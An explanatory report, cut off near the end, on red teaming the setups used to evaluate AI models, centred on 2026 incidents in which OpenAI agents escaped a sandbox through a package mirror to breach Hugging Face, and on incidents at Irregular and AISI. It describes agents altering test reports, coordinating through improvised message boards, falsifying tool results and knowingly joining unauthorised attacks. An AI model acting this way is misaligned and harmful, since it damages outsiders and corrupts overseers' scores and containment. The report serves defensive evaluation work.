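# Red teaming the setups in which AI models are evaluated

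## What an evaluation setup consists of, and how testing it differs from testing the model

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a task and scores what it produces. Developers use evaluations to decide which safeguards a new model needs before release, customers use them to compare models, and government bodies use them to assess whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The evaluation setup is everything around the model in such a test: the tasks, the software that runs the model, the computing environment it works in, the network rules, the grader, the monitoring and the records.

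Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find faults. In AI, the term usually refers to attacks on the model. Setup red teaming applies the same method to the evaluation setup, and events in 2026 gave evaluators reason to consider it. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated audit that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) without solving any of the tasks.

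### From the task to the score

The simplest evaluation consists of a question, an answer and a rule for grading the answer. An agent evaluation needs more, because an agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, running commands, editing files and responding to the results. For example, an evaluator might want to know how well a model fixes bugs in Python software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a real benchmark of this type, SWE-bench Verified, which gives the agent a bug report from a public code repository and then runs the repository's tests on the fix.

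The run begins with the task files: a description of the fault, a copy of the code, and the tests that a correct repair should pass. The evaluator assumes that the task has a solution, that the description covers everything the tests check, and that the files do not give the answer away. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found tests that expected a script in a particular location that the description did not specify. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents looking up the future state of the code in the repository's own history.

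The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, runs it and collects the result. Anthropic divides it into an agent harness, which turns the model's output into actions, and an evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and totals the scores. In Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the harness sits outside the environment where the agent works and sends commands into it, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The evaluator trusts that the data returned from that environment cannot harm the program that reads it. AISI notes the risk that agents might in future use injection attacks, which disguise commands as data, to target Inspect's own code.

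The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the model can read, change or contact. AISI considers three aspects of these limits: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the model can reach over a network. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, so their security depends on their configuration, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026). Even a closed sandbox can leak information to the agent inside it. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside network access except the proxies that connected it to its language model, and told it to find out what it could. The agent identified AISI, whose name appeared in the network configuration and in security certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name and worked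 out part of the cloud infrastructure.

Blocking all network access would be safest, but the agent in the Python case has to install the packages that the software depends on. OpenAI met the same need with a mirror, an internal service that passes on public software packages so that the sandboxes don't have to contact the public internet for them. OpenAI also let some workloads read web content through a centrally controlled cache. An evaluator who allows such services trusts each one to do only its one job. Houlamy and colleagues observe that restricting destinations gives no protection when the agent goes through a permitted one, which is how the agents got out in the Hugging Face case.

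When the agent stops, the grader turns its work into a score. A grader can be a program, a model or a person. For a coding task it is usually a program that runs the tests and reads the report they produce, and the difficulty is that the tests have to run the agent's code, which can interfere with whatever surrounds it. Houlamy and colleagues compared how existing frameworks deal with this:

- The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's changes in a fresh container but takes its verdict from the test log.
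- The Task Standard of METR, an independent evaluator, runs the scoring code in the agent's own container and relies on separate user accounts to keep the two apart.
- Inspect runs its scorers outside the sandbox, though a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically goes back into the sandbox to do so.

In each framework, the evaluator trusts a measurement made in a place that the agent's code can alter. The grader receives that measurement across a trust boundary, a point where one part of a system accepts data or requests from a part it should not trust. Graders that are themselves AI models may also be unreliable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed red-teaming tools and found that more than half of those that run tests use AI scorers, but that the documentation does not discuss how reliable the scores are.

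Monitoring takes place during the run and should raise an alarm when the agent strays from its task. The evaluator trusts that the right behaviour will trigger the alarm and that somebody with the authority to stop the run will answer it. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), an evaluation's security claim should cover stop conditions and who is responsible for responding, along with scope, outbound traffic, privileges and telemetry.

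The records let people reconstruct the run afterwards. The main one is the transcript, the log of the model's outputs, tool calls and their results. Staff at CAISI, the AI standards centre within NIST, cannot read every transcript by hand, so they use language models to search them for cheating against a list of known risks (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). The search can find only what a transcript holds, and *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) notes that transcripts omit facts on the host's side, such as which directories the sandbox could access and how the grader's inputs were put together. The evaluator also trusts that the agent could not edit the record. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a training environment in which agents can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, is therefore designed to log every tool call outside it. Its designers rejected fingerprinting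 the checking tools inside the sandbox as circular, since the agent could also replace the program that computes the fingerprint.

Another organisation may make or run any of these parts. The mirror in OpenAI's setup, for example, ran JFrog's Artifactory software on OpenAI's own machines. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists container images and package registries among the supply-chain routes into a test. An outside organisation may also run the whole evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that developers allow AISI to test their models with misuse filters switched off. A developer that grants this access relies on network rules and alarms it does not control.

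### Red teaming in armies, computer security and AI

Red teaming grew out of war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the Prussian army of the early 19th century and then to simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The US military formally used the term as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security experts then adopted the term for exercises in which they attack their own organisation's systems and practices. The definition in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes limits on the attack to prevent lasting damage. Such limits matter when someone attacks an evaluation setup while other people's tests are running on it.

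In AI, "red teaming" has a looser meaning. CSET wrote in 2025 that to many people an AI red team is a group of testers who try to make a model produce unwanted output, often by trying one prompt after another. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* describes adversarial test cases that help uncover unsafe, insecure or policy-violating behaviour before deployment. The target can be a finished product as well as a bare model. Some definitions are broad enough to include infrastructure. The one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions "infrastructural threats", but *STAR* (2024), which adopts that definition, tests only model behaviour.

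CSET also found that most AI red-teaming exercises examine a single model apart from the systems around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, partly so that AI red teams will examine components that contain no AI. Because an evaluation setup consists mostly of such components, testing it is closer to cyber red teaming than to what most AI red teams do now, though model graders and AI monitors also call for AI red-teaming skills.

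Red teaming a model and red teaming a setup both start from a threat model, which describes the system, the adversary and the weakness in question. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to try to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about con artists, and it learns little about one threat by testing for the other. The adversary in a model test is typically a user who wants something harmful from the model, while in a setup test it is mainly the agent being evaluated. Zheng and colleagues define the adversary as that agent together with any untrusted code it runs, and allow it to issue any command, edit files and exploit mistakes in the task or the harness.

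### Model red teaming and setup red teaming compared

| | Model red teaming | Setup red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model, or a product built on it | The tasks, harness, sandbox, network, grader, monitoring and records |
| Attacker | A person or program in the role of a user, usually a hostile one | A person or program in the role of the agent under test, or of an outsider |
| What counts as success | The model does something harmful or forbidden | The setup gives a false score, lets an action out, misses an alarm or loses evidence |
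| Who fixes the fault | The model's developer | Whoever owns the faulty part: benchmark author, evaluator, infrastructure team or supplier |
| What a finding says about past results | The same model may have behaved this way elsewhere | Scores from that setup need a second look, for every model that went through it |

In the invented Python evaluation, one task might ask the agent to correct a function that miscounts leap years. Suppose the agent fails, but alters the test report to show every test as passed, and the grader awards full marks. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of fault in SWE-bench.

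A model tester who reads the transcript learns that this model cheats. The developer can respond with further training, but even if that training works perfectly, the grader still accepts altered reports, and the next model, perhaps from another developer, may well try the same thing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability.

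A setup tester does not need a model that misbehaves. She submits a repair that she knows is wrong, along with an altered test report. If the repair passes, she knows that the grader relies on the report. The evaluator can then move the expected answers and the verdict to a place that the agent's code cannot reach, as Houlamy and colleagues do. Altering the report then no longer helps the model in this evaluation, but the model itself has not changed. It may well alter the test report in a customer's project too, where the owner looks at little else.

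Published definitions of cheating differ in the same way. AISI defines it by the agent's conduct, as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, defines it as the model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task was implemented. CAISI states that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. NIST treats willingness to break the spirit of an instruction as an important but separate issue. Under CAISI's definition, a model can cheat without breaking any written rule, and the only fix needed may be to the setup.

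An exploitable fault in an evaluation setup puts every score from that setup in question, but it does not prove that any agent used the fault. Zheng and colleagues describe a data-matching task in Terminal-Bench 3 whose answer labels were accessible over the network. One agent solved the task from the data supplied and another copied the labels, and both received the same reward. An evaluator needs evidence from each run to tell such runs apart, and the scores stay in doubt where that evidence no longer exists.

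### A wrong score, and damage outside the test

A faulty setup can cause harm in two ways, and the people who suffer are usually different. A wrong score misleads those who rely on the result. Failed containment harms people who never agreed to take part in a test. (Containment means keeping the effects of a test inside the systems authorised for it.)

Cheating distorts scores much more in some setups than in others. In CAISI's own logs, Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and in 0.1% to 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the type of cheating. They found it in 4.8% of runs on an internal benchmark that asks agents to exploit a known vulnerability, because agents crashed the target server by other means and the grader counted that as a success. These figures are lower bounds, since they include only what the reviewers caught.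 NIST reports that models' scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmark answers were available. Cheating also skews comparisons between models, because a model that follows the intent of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

Flaws in the setup can also make scores too low. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. A researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was a longer decimal. Anthropic says the model scored 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive agent harness. Some of that gain presumably came from the new harness, which is also part of the setup.

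An evaluator has to test both the containment and the scoring, because either can fail without the other and fixing one does not fix the other. In the leap-year example, the score is wrong even though nothing leaves the sandbox. An agent can also solve its task properly but damage a stranger's server on the way.

The harms can have a common cause, though. According to OpenAI's (2026) disclosure, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the solutions to their test, so the same activity threatened both the score and a third party's systems. Faults in the task files can also cause both harms. AISI examined runs from its own cyber tests after agents targeted real people. In some of these runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking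 methods, but it adds that this cannot be the full explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Even so, checking that a task has a solution helps to contain agents as well as to score them correctly.

### Why capability tests run with safeguards reduced

A capability evaluation is meant to measure the most that a model can do. Models in public use have safeguards, including classifiers, which are filters that detect and block misuse. If a model scores badly on a hacking test with the classifiers on, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is weak or the filter is strong. The difference matters because a capable attacker might find a way around the filter. AISI therefore tests under conditions meant to resemble what such an attacker could do, with classifiers off and, in the July 2026 evaluation, with open access to the internet.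 It calls these choices common practice in frontier evaluations. OpenAI also estimates maximum cyber capability without its production classifiers, and says it deliberately left other deployment safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A cyber evaluation has fewer barriers between the agent and the outside world than a public deployment does. A person who asks a public model to attack a company has to get past the model's training and the classifiers before network access matters. In a cyber evaluation, the task itself calls for an attack, the classifiers are off and the agent has the tools it needs, so the sandbox, the network rules and the monitoring have to stop whatever the model's training does not. OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement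 after the event, but if it is right, the test lacked a safeguard that ordinary customers' sessions have.

Evaluators can switch off a classifier without loosening the network or weakening monitoring, because a classifier affects what the model will do, while the other two affect where its actions can go. Network restrictions conflict with realistic testing only for some tasks, which need the open internet to be realistic. AISI had judged the risk of allowing that access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it writes that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

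## How evaluation environments failed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations' cyber evaluations turned out to have affected people or systems outside the test. Only OpenAI's agents had escaped their environment. OpenAI had closed its network except for a few permitted services, and the agents broke out through one of them. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, ran environments that were connected to the internet by mistake. AISI had opened its network on purpose.

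### OpenAI: a way out through the package service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks software through a specified vulnerability and retrieves a flag, a string of secret data that proves the attack worked. Each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other. Agents requested software packages from Artifactory, an internal mirror. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

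Artifactory was a weak point for two reasons. It needed internet access to work, so an agent that could control what it fetched had internet access too. Many workloads also shared one instance and one credential, and the software does not keep its users' activity apart, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

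Agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks before the break-in. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to make the service fetch outside material. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and agents that found such notes added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.

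On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that Artifactory was being used as a message board and to reach other machines, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI investigated again, found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline, blocked the paths it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or what it meant.

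The repair held for about two days. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July and blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses that day. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page. By that evening, agents had a new message board. On 9 July, an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, as intended. The agent then bypassed those controls by going through Artifactory, using a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to anyone who could have fixed it.

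The next day an agent found 14 access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing system to return secrets from the server. That afternoon agents began running commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from a single worker process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents used a sandbox at Modal, a cloud provider, as their base. A Modal customer had left an application there open to anyone. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

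Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged it. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in one run with key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. On 20 July, nine days after the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked for help revoking them. Hugging Face had already done so, and according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

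Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, the problem was mostly a failure to act. An alert reached staff, who diagnosed the activity largely correctly but let the run continue. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

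### The number of agents and their apparent motive

Hugging Face's technical timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to a single agent and reconstructs about 17,600 of its actions. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from inside OpenAI and could tell the agents apart. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two accounts are compatible because Hugging Face saw actions arriving from one outside base and could not count the agents behind them.

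The accounts differ more on the agents' motive. Hugging Face believes the agents came to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI writes that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for solutions. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. Many had tasks that could not be solved that way. They hoped other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would show them how to get past the check.

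OpenAI had not implemented that check. An agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks, and the evaluation would have recorded successful attacks that never took place. Both the grader and the network were therefore faulty, and the agents kept hacking partly because they thought the grader was stricter than it was.

Wijk and colleagues have better evidence on motive because they read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from the agents' actions. The five customer datasets that the agents opened at Hugging Face fit either account. Hugging Face has since replaced its stronger language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections to the benchmark, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

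The investigators acknowledged several limits. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contain tool results that the agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified results unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

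### Conflicting counts of flaws and days

Published counts of the flaws in Artifactory range from one to eight because they measure different things. Hugging Face's timeline mentions one zero-day, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* refers to "chained vulnerabilities". According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), the release notes for the corrected version credit OpenAI with eight entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI says its agents escaped in July through one previously unknown flaw, but they used others for other purposes: one in June to become administrators, one on 9 July to plant a doctored file in Artifactory's cache, and one on 13 July to run code on Artifactory itself. The eight entries cover the flaws OpenAI reported for that release, regardless of their role in the escape.

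Configuration probably mattered too. According to ToolsLib (2026), the release notes describe the chain of flaws as critical when the Anonymous Access setting is on. JFrog ships the software with that setting off and advises against turning it on in production. In OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained anonymous access tokens on 9 July, which suggests that its installation allowed such access. If so, someone reviewing the settings could have raised a concern before anyone knew of a zero-day.

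Hugging Face's systems also had flaws. In its first notice, the company listed two ways to run code through a dataset, but it later corrected this in a timeline, explaining that one ran code and the other only disclosed files. OpenAI also reported a third technique, which returned a small piece of a server's memory.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers four and a half days, from early on 9 July, when agents were still working through other companies' systems, to the afternoon of 13 July. A passage that the forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives "roughly two and a half days", which counts only the time inside Hugging Face and matches the period from the first leaked secrets on 11 July. A longer count is more useful for judging when a test could have caught the fault, because agents first reached the internet through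 Artifactory on 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

### Irregular: a connection that should not have existed

Irregular's environments should have been closed, but a configuration error connected them to the internet, so the agents in them could reach it without a zero-day. Anthropic found out what its models had done there by reviewing its records of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which it identified three incidents spread over six runs.

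Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, which ran on 15 systems. The misconfigured evaluations went back to April, so the fault may have existed for about three months before anyone outside the companies involved heard of it.

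Because there were only six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, an evaluator who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Checking the environment directly is much easier, because a tester can try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox. If the connection succeeds, the sandbox has the fault, whether or not any agent has used it.

An unintended network connection caused all three of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also had cases linked to Irregular. Because these cases share a supplier, they probably share that cause too, but each developer would need the network configuration of its own runs to confirm it. The Hugging Face break-in also involved OpenAI but had a different cause. That evaluation had a working network boundary, and OpenAI's agents got around it. Dubach notes that OpenAI later described the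 incidents involving Irregular and AISI as separate.

### AISI: an open network and agents that left their task

AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and some of these actions targeted real people. AISI had allowed the agents open internet access based on a risk judgement that dated from earlier models.

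The fault lay in the risk assessment behind the network's configuration. No sandbox failed, and the network worked as AISI had configured it, so a narrow test of containment would have found nothing wrong. AISI established the extent of the fault by examining the runs after agents had acted against outsiders. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as evidence that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

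AISI counted every unsanctioned action and found them in about 8% of its runs. Anthropic looked for incidents that affected real organisations and found them in 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. These rates cannot be used to rank the models, because the tasks and the counting criteria differed. At AISI's rate, a rehearsal of 20 runs would have nearly a one in five chance of showing no unsanctioned actions.

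### Faulty environment or faulty model

OpenAI's publications support both explanations of the Hugging Face incident, that the fault lay in the models and that it lay in their environment. In its summary, OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of very persistent models and two features of their environment, impossible tasks and messages from other agents.

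There is good evidence that the environment was at fault. According to OpenAI, no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved through the specified vulnerability. The two figures may differ because an agent can obtain the right flag without using that vulnerability, and OpenAI's grader accepted such flags. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also reran the evaluation on the same models with the harness and instructions that it uses in its coding product, and their tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

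But an agent given an impossible task can report that it failed instead of breaking into a company. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, then joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent declined, so refusing was possible in the same environment. The access was unauthorised, but the agents do not seem to have been out to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

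Training connects the two explanations. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a post on a mock social media site, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model. Agents running on that model had also trained during the weeks when Artifactory offered a message board and a route to the internet. Faulty training environments helped produce the behaviour that later defeated the evaluation environment, so it makes little sense to attribute the whole incident to either explanation alone.

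The environment was more to blame at Irregular, where someone had left open a connection that should have been closed. AISI's results are the clearest evidence of faulty model behaviour, because agents exceeded their instructions without a barrier failing. However, a misconfigured prompt contributed to some of those runs.

Evaluators have reason to test the setup whichever explanation is right, because the containment has to hold even when the agent behaves badly. But when a task needs the open internet, as in AISI's case, there is no closed boundary to test, and evaluators have to rely on the model's restraint and on someone being ready to stop the run.

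### Tests that could have exposed the failures

It is easier to choose the right test after a failure than before it, and each of these tests would have left something undiscovered.

| Kind of failure | Prior test that could have exposed it | What that test would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted service gives agents a way out (OpenAI) | A tester with an agent's permissions tries to reach an outside address through the package service, and tries again after every repair | Zero-days beyond the tester's skill or time; OpenAI's agents found a new route within about two days of the rebuild |
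| Agents in separate runs exchange messages (OpenAI) | A tester leaves a harmless marker in one run and looks for it from another | Channels the tester did not think of, and what hundreds of cooperating agents would do with one |
| Staff see an alert and let the run continue (OpenAI) | An unannounced drill simulates an escape and measures the time until someone stops the run | Activity that sets off no alert, and real cases that look more ambiguous than the drill |
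| Tasks are impossible and the grader ignores how the agent got the flag (OpenAI) | An expert attempts each task by the intended route, and a tester submits a correct flag obtained in another way | Tasks whose solvability experts cannot settle, and agents' false beliefs about the grader |
| A closed environment has an internet connection (Irregular) | A tester tries to contact an outside address from inside every environment before the runs start | Connections that appear later, or indirect routes through another service |
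| Agents with permitted internet access leave their task (AISI) | Each new model first does the task on a closed network with simulated people and services | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that occurs only on the real internet |

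## What analysts recommend and what evaluators have changed

After the incidents, industry analysts mostly asked AI developers for stronger isolation, and some also wanted that isolation tested before an evaluation begins. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have since rebuilt many of their controls. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe attacking those controls themselves, and OpenAI, whose environment had failed, called most explicitly for doing this continuously.

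### What the analysts asked for

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, made the most detailed request. It wants security leaders to govern high-capability evaluations as offensive operations, because a test that removes a model's safeguards or rewards long attacks carries the same kind of risk. Before such a test begins, Forrester would require:

- a threat model and independent containment tests
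- controls on outbound traffic
- kill criteria, which are conditions for stopping the run
- a named owner for any incident, a procedure for notifying outsiders, and a plan for keeping evidence

Kill criteria might have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. With a written rule to end any run that reached other machines through the package service, the staff would have had much less to decide.

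Forrester also asks for "continuous assurance" in evaluations but does not define the phrase, which could mean repeated attacks on the sandbox or reading logs and rechecking settings. The containment tests come closest to setup red teaming, and Forrester places them before the run without saying how often to repeat them. The firm has a commercial interest in its recommendations, since it ties most of its seven priorities to its own AEGIS framework or its other research and invites clients to book sessions on them.

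Forrester also recommends treating benchmark design as a security control. It argues that a benchmark that rewards success and ignores boundary violations gives a model every reason to look for unintended routes. The ExploitGym agents complicate this advice, because they attacked Hugging Face partly in the belief that a scorer would penalise shortcuts. A penalty for shortcuts probably works better if the agent can also stop without losing out. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is making wider use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

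Montenegro and Ashley (2026), analysts at Futurum, another research and advisory firm, make a simpler and stricter demand in *So This Is How AIs Attack*. They write that testing offensive cyber capability without guardrails requires hard isolation, several layers deep, with no route to any external network. They think OpenAI was wrong to leave a live network channel open. They also point out that on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI published an account of the same unreleased model repeatedly working around the company's internal sandboxes in other tests. The date of that post does not show what OpenAI knew when the evaluation started, but OpenAI's later timeline helps, since it records that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Futurum discloses that it does paid work for many technology companies, including some that the article mentions.

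By contrast, Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, an article on the website of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, argues that nobody could have predicted the agents' behaviour, so security should rest on a boundary outside the model. The claim about prediction is too strong, because OpenAI had received warnings for weeks, but the case for an external boundary doesn't depend on it. Borah's recommendations include using short-lived credentials, monitoring whole sequences of actions, adding checkpoints that can block an action before it runs, and buying additional protection from specialist AI security vendors.

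### Who calls for continuous red teaming

None of Forrester, Futurum's analysts or Borah explicitly calls for continuous red teaming of evaluation setups. Analysts more often recommend red teaming models and products. For example, in a July Gartner note, *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, Schmidt and Xu (2026) discussed GPT-Red, an automated tool for internal adversarial testing. They expect vendors that adopt robust automated red teaming to earn trust and stay compliant as regulators and customers ask for more.

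Gartner's public summary of the note covers AI products and services and does not mention evaluation setups. A company could follow all of the summary's advice and still evaluate its models in a sandbox left connected to the internet. Gartner sells the full text to clients. It published the note on 17 July, four days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

In its technical report, OpenAI explicitly calls on organisations to continuously use their own red-team agents to try to break the security invariants of their production environments. An invariant is a condition that should always hold, for example that no sandbox can reach the public internet. OpenAI recommends this because these environments change quickly. A single mistake, or several unrelated changes over days or weeks, can open a gap, so an invariant that held when it was established may no longer hold a few months later.

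OpenAI plans "continuous agentic red teaming" of its own research environments, with AI agents playing the attacker. In August it was still doing the initial assessments through its existing red-team processes and working towards a more autonomous process. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this recommendation too, because it sells access to the kind of model that would do the work.

### Secure design or more testing

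Many security specialists would put the effort into design instead. The main reason is that testing may uncover vulnerabilities but cannot prove that none exist, as Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. He wants architectures that prevent an agent from causing unintended harm however it interprets its surroundings.

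The Hugging Face break-in supports him. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and agents still got out by chaining together flaws that were unknown at the time. When OpenAI repaired the package service, agents found another way out in about two days. A tester has to find every usable flaw, because agents can escape through any one that is missed. If the evaluator removes the package service and copies the necessary software into the sandbox in advance, no flaw in that service, known or unknown, can open a route to the internet.

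In comments to SecurityInfoWatch, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, also advised relying on controls rather than on a model's intent, including isolation, least privilege (giving each agent only the access it needs) and kill switches. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence for a unit of Sophos, goes further in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, saying that such a test should run in a completely air-gapped environment, cut off from the internet. All three work for security vendors, and their advice suits their employers' business interests, as OpenAI's advice suits its own.

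Even a secure design needs checking. The design of Irregular's environments would have kept agents off the internet, but the environments were misconfigured. Evaluators who decide on an air gap still have to check that the environment is actually isolated.

A complete air gap is also difficult to build for an AI agent. When an outside organisation tests a model, the model often runs on the developer's servers, so a connection must carry its instructions into the sandbox and the results back out. Anthropic's strict new default forbids internet access but still permits a connection to the model's programming interface. The evaluator could avoid that connection by putting the model's hardware behind the air gap too, but the developer would then have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Most outside evaluations therefore still have at least one channel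 to test.

The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. Varadarajan says that organisations cannot rely on testing alone, which still allows for testing, and OpenAI wants its red-team agents to work alongside several independent layers of control. Neither side would rely on the model's restraint. They still disagree about how to prioritise engineering time, and the right choice depends on the type of fault. Removing a connection protects against zero-days better than testing it does, because even skilled testers may miss the flaw. For misconfigurations, a simple test takes little effort and is very effective. It makes sense to remove every connection the evaluation doesn't need and then attack the rest. Similar reasoning applies to scoring, where some graders have faults that no patch can remove.

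### What AISI changed

AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It has since promised three kinds of changes.

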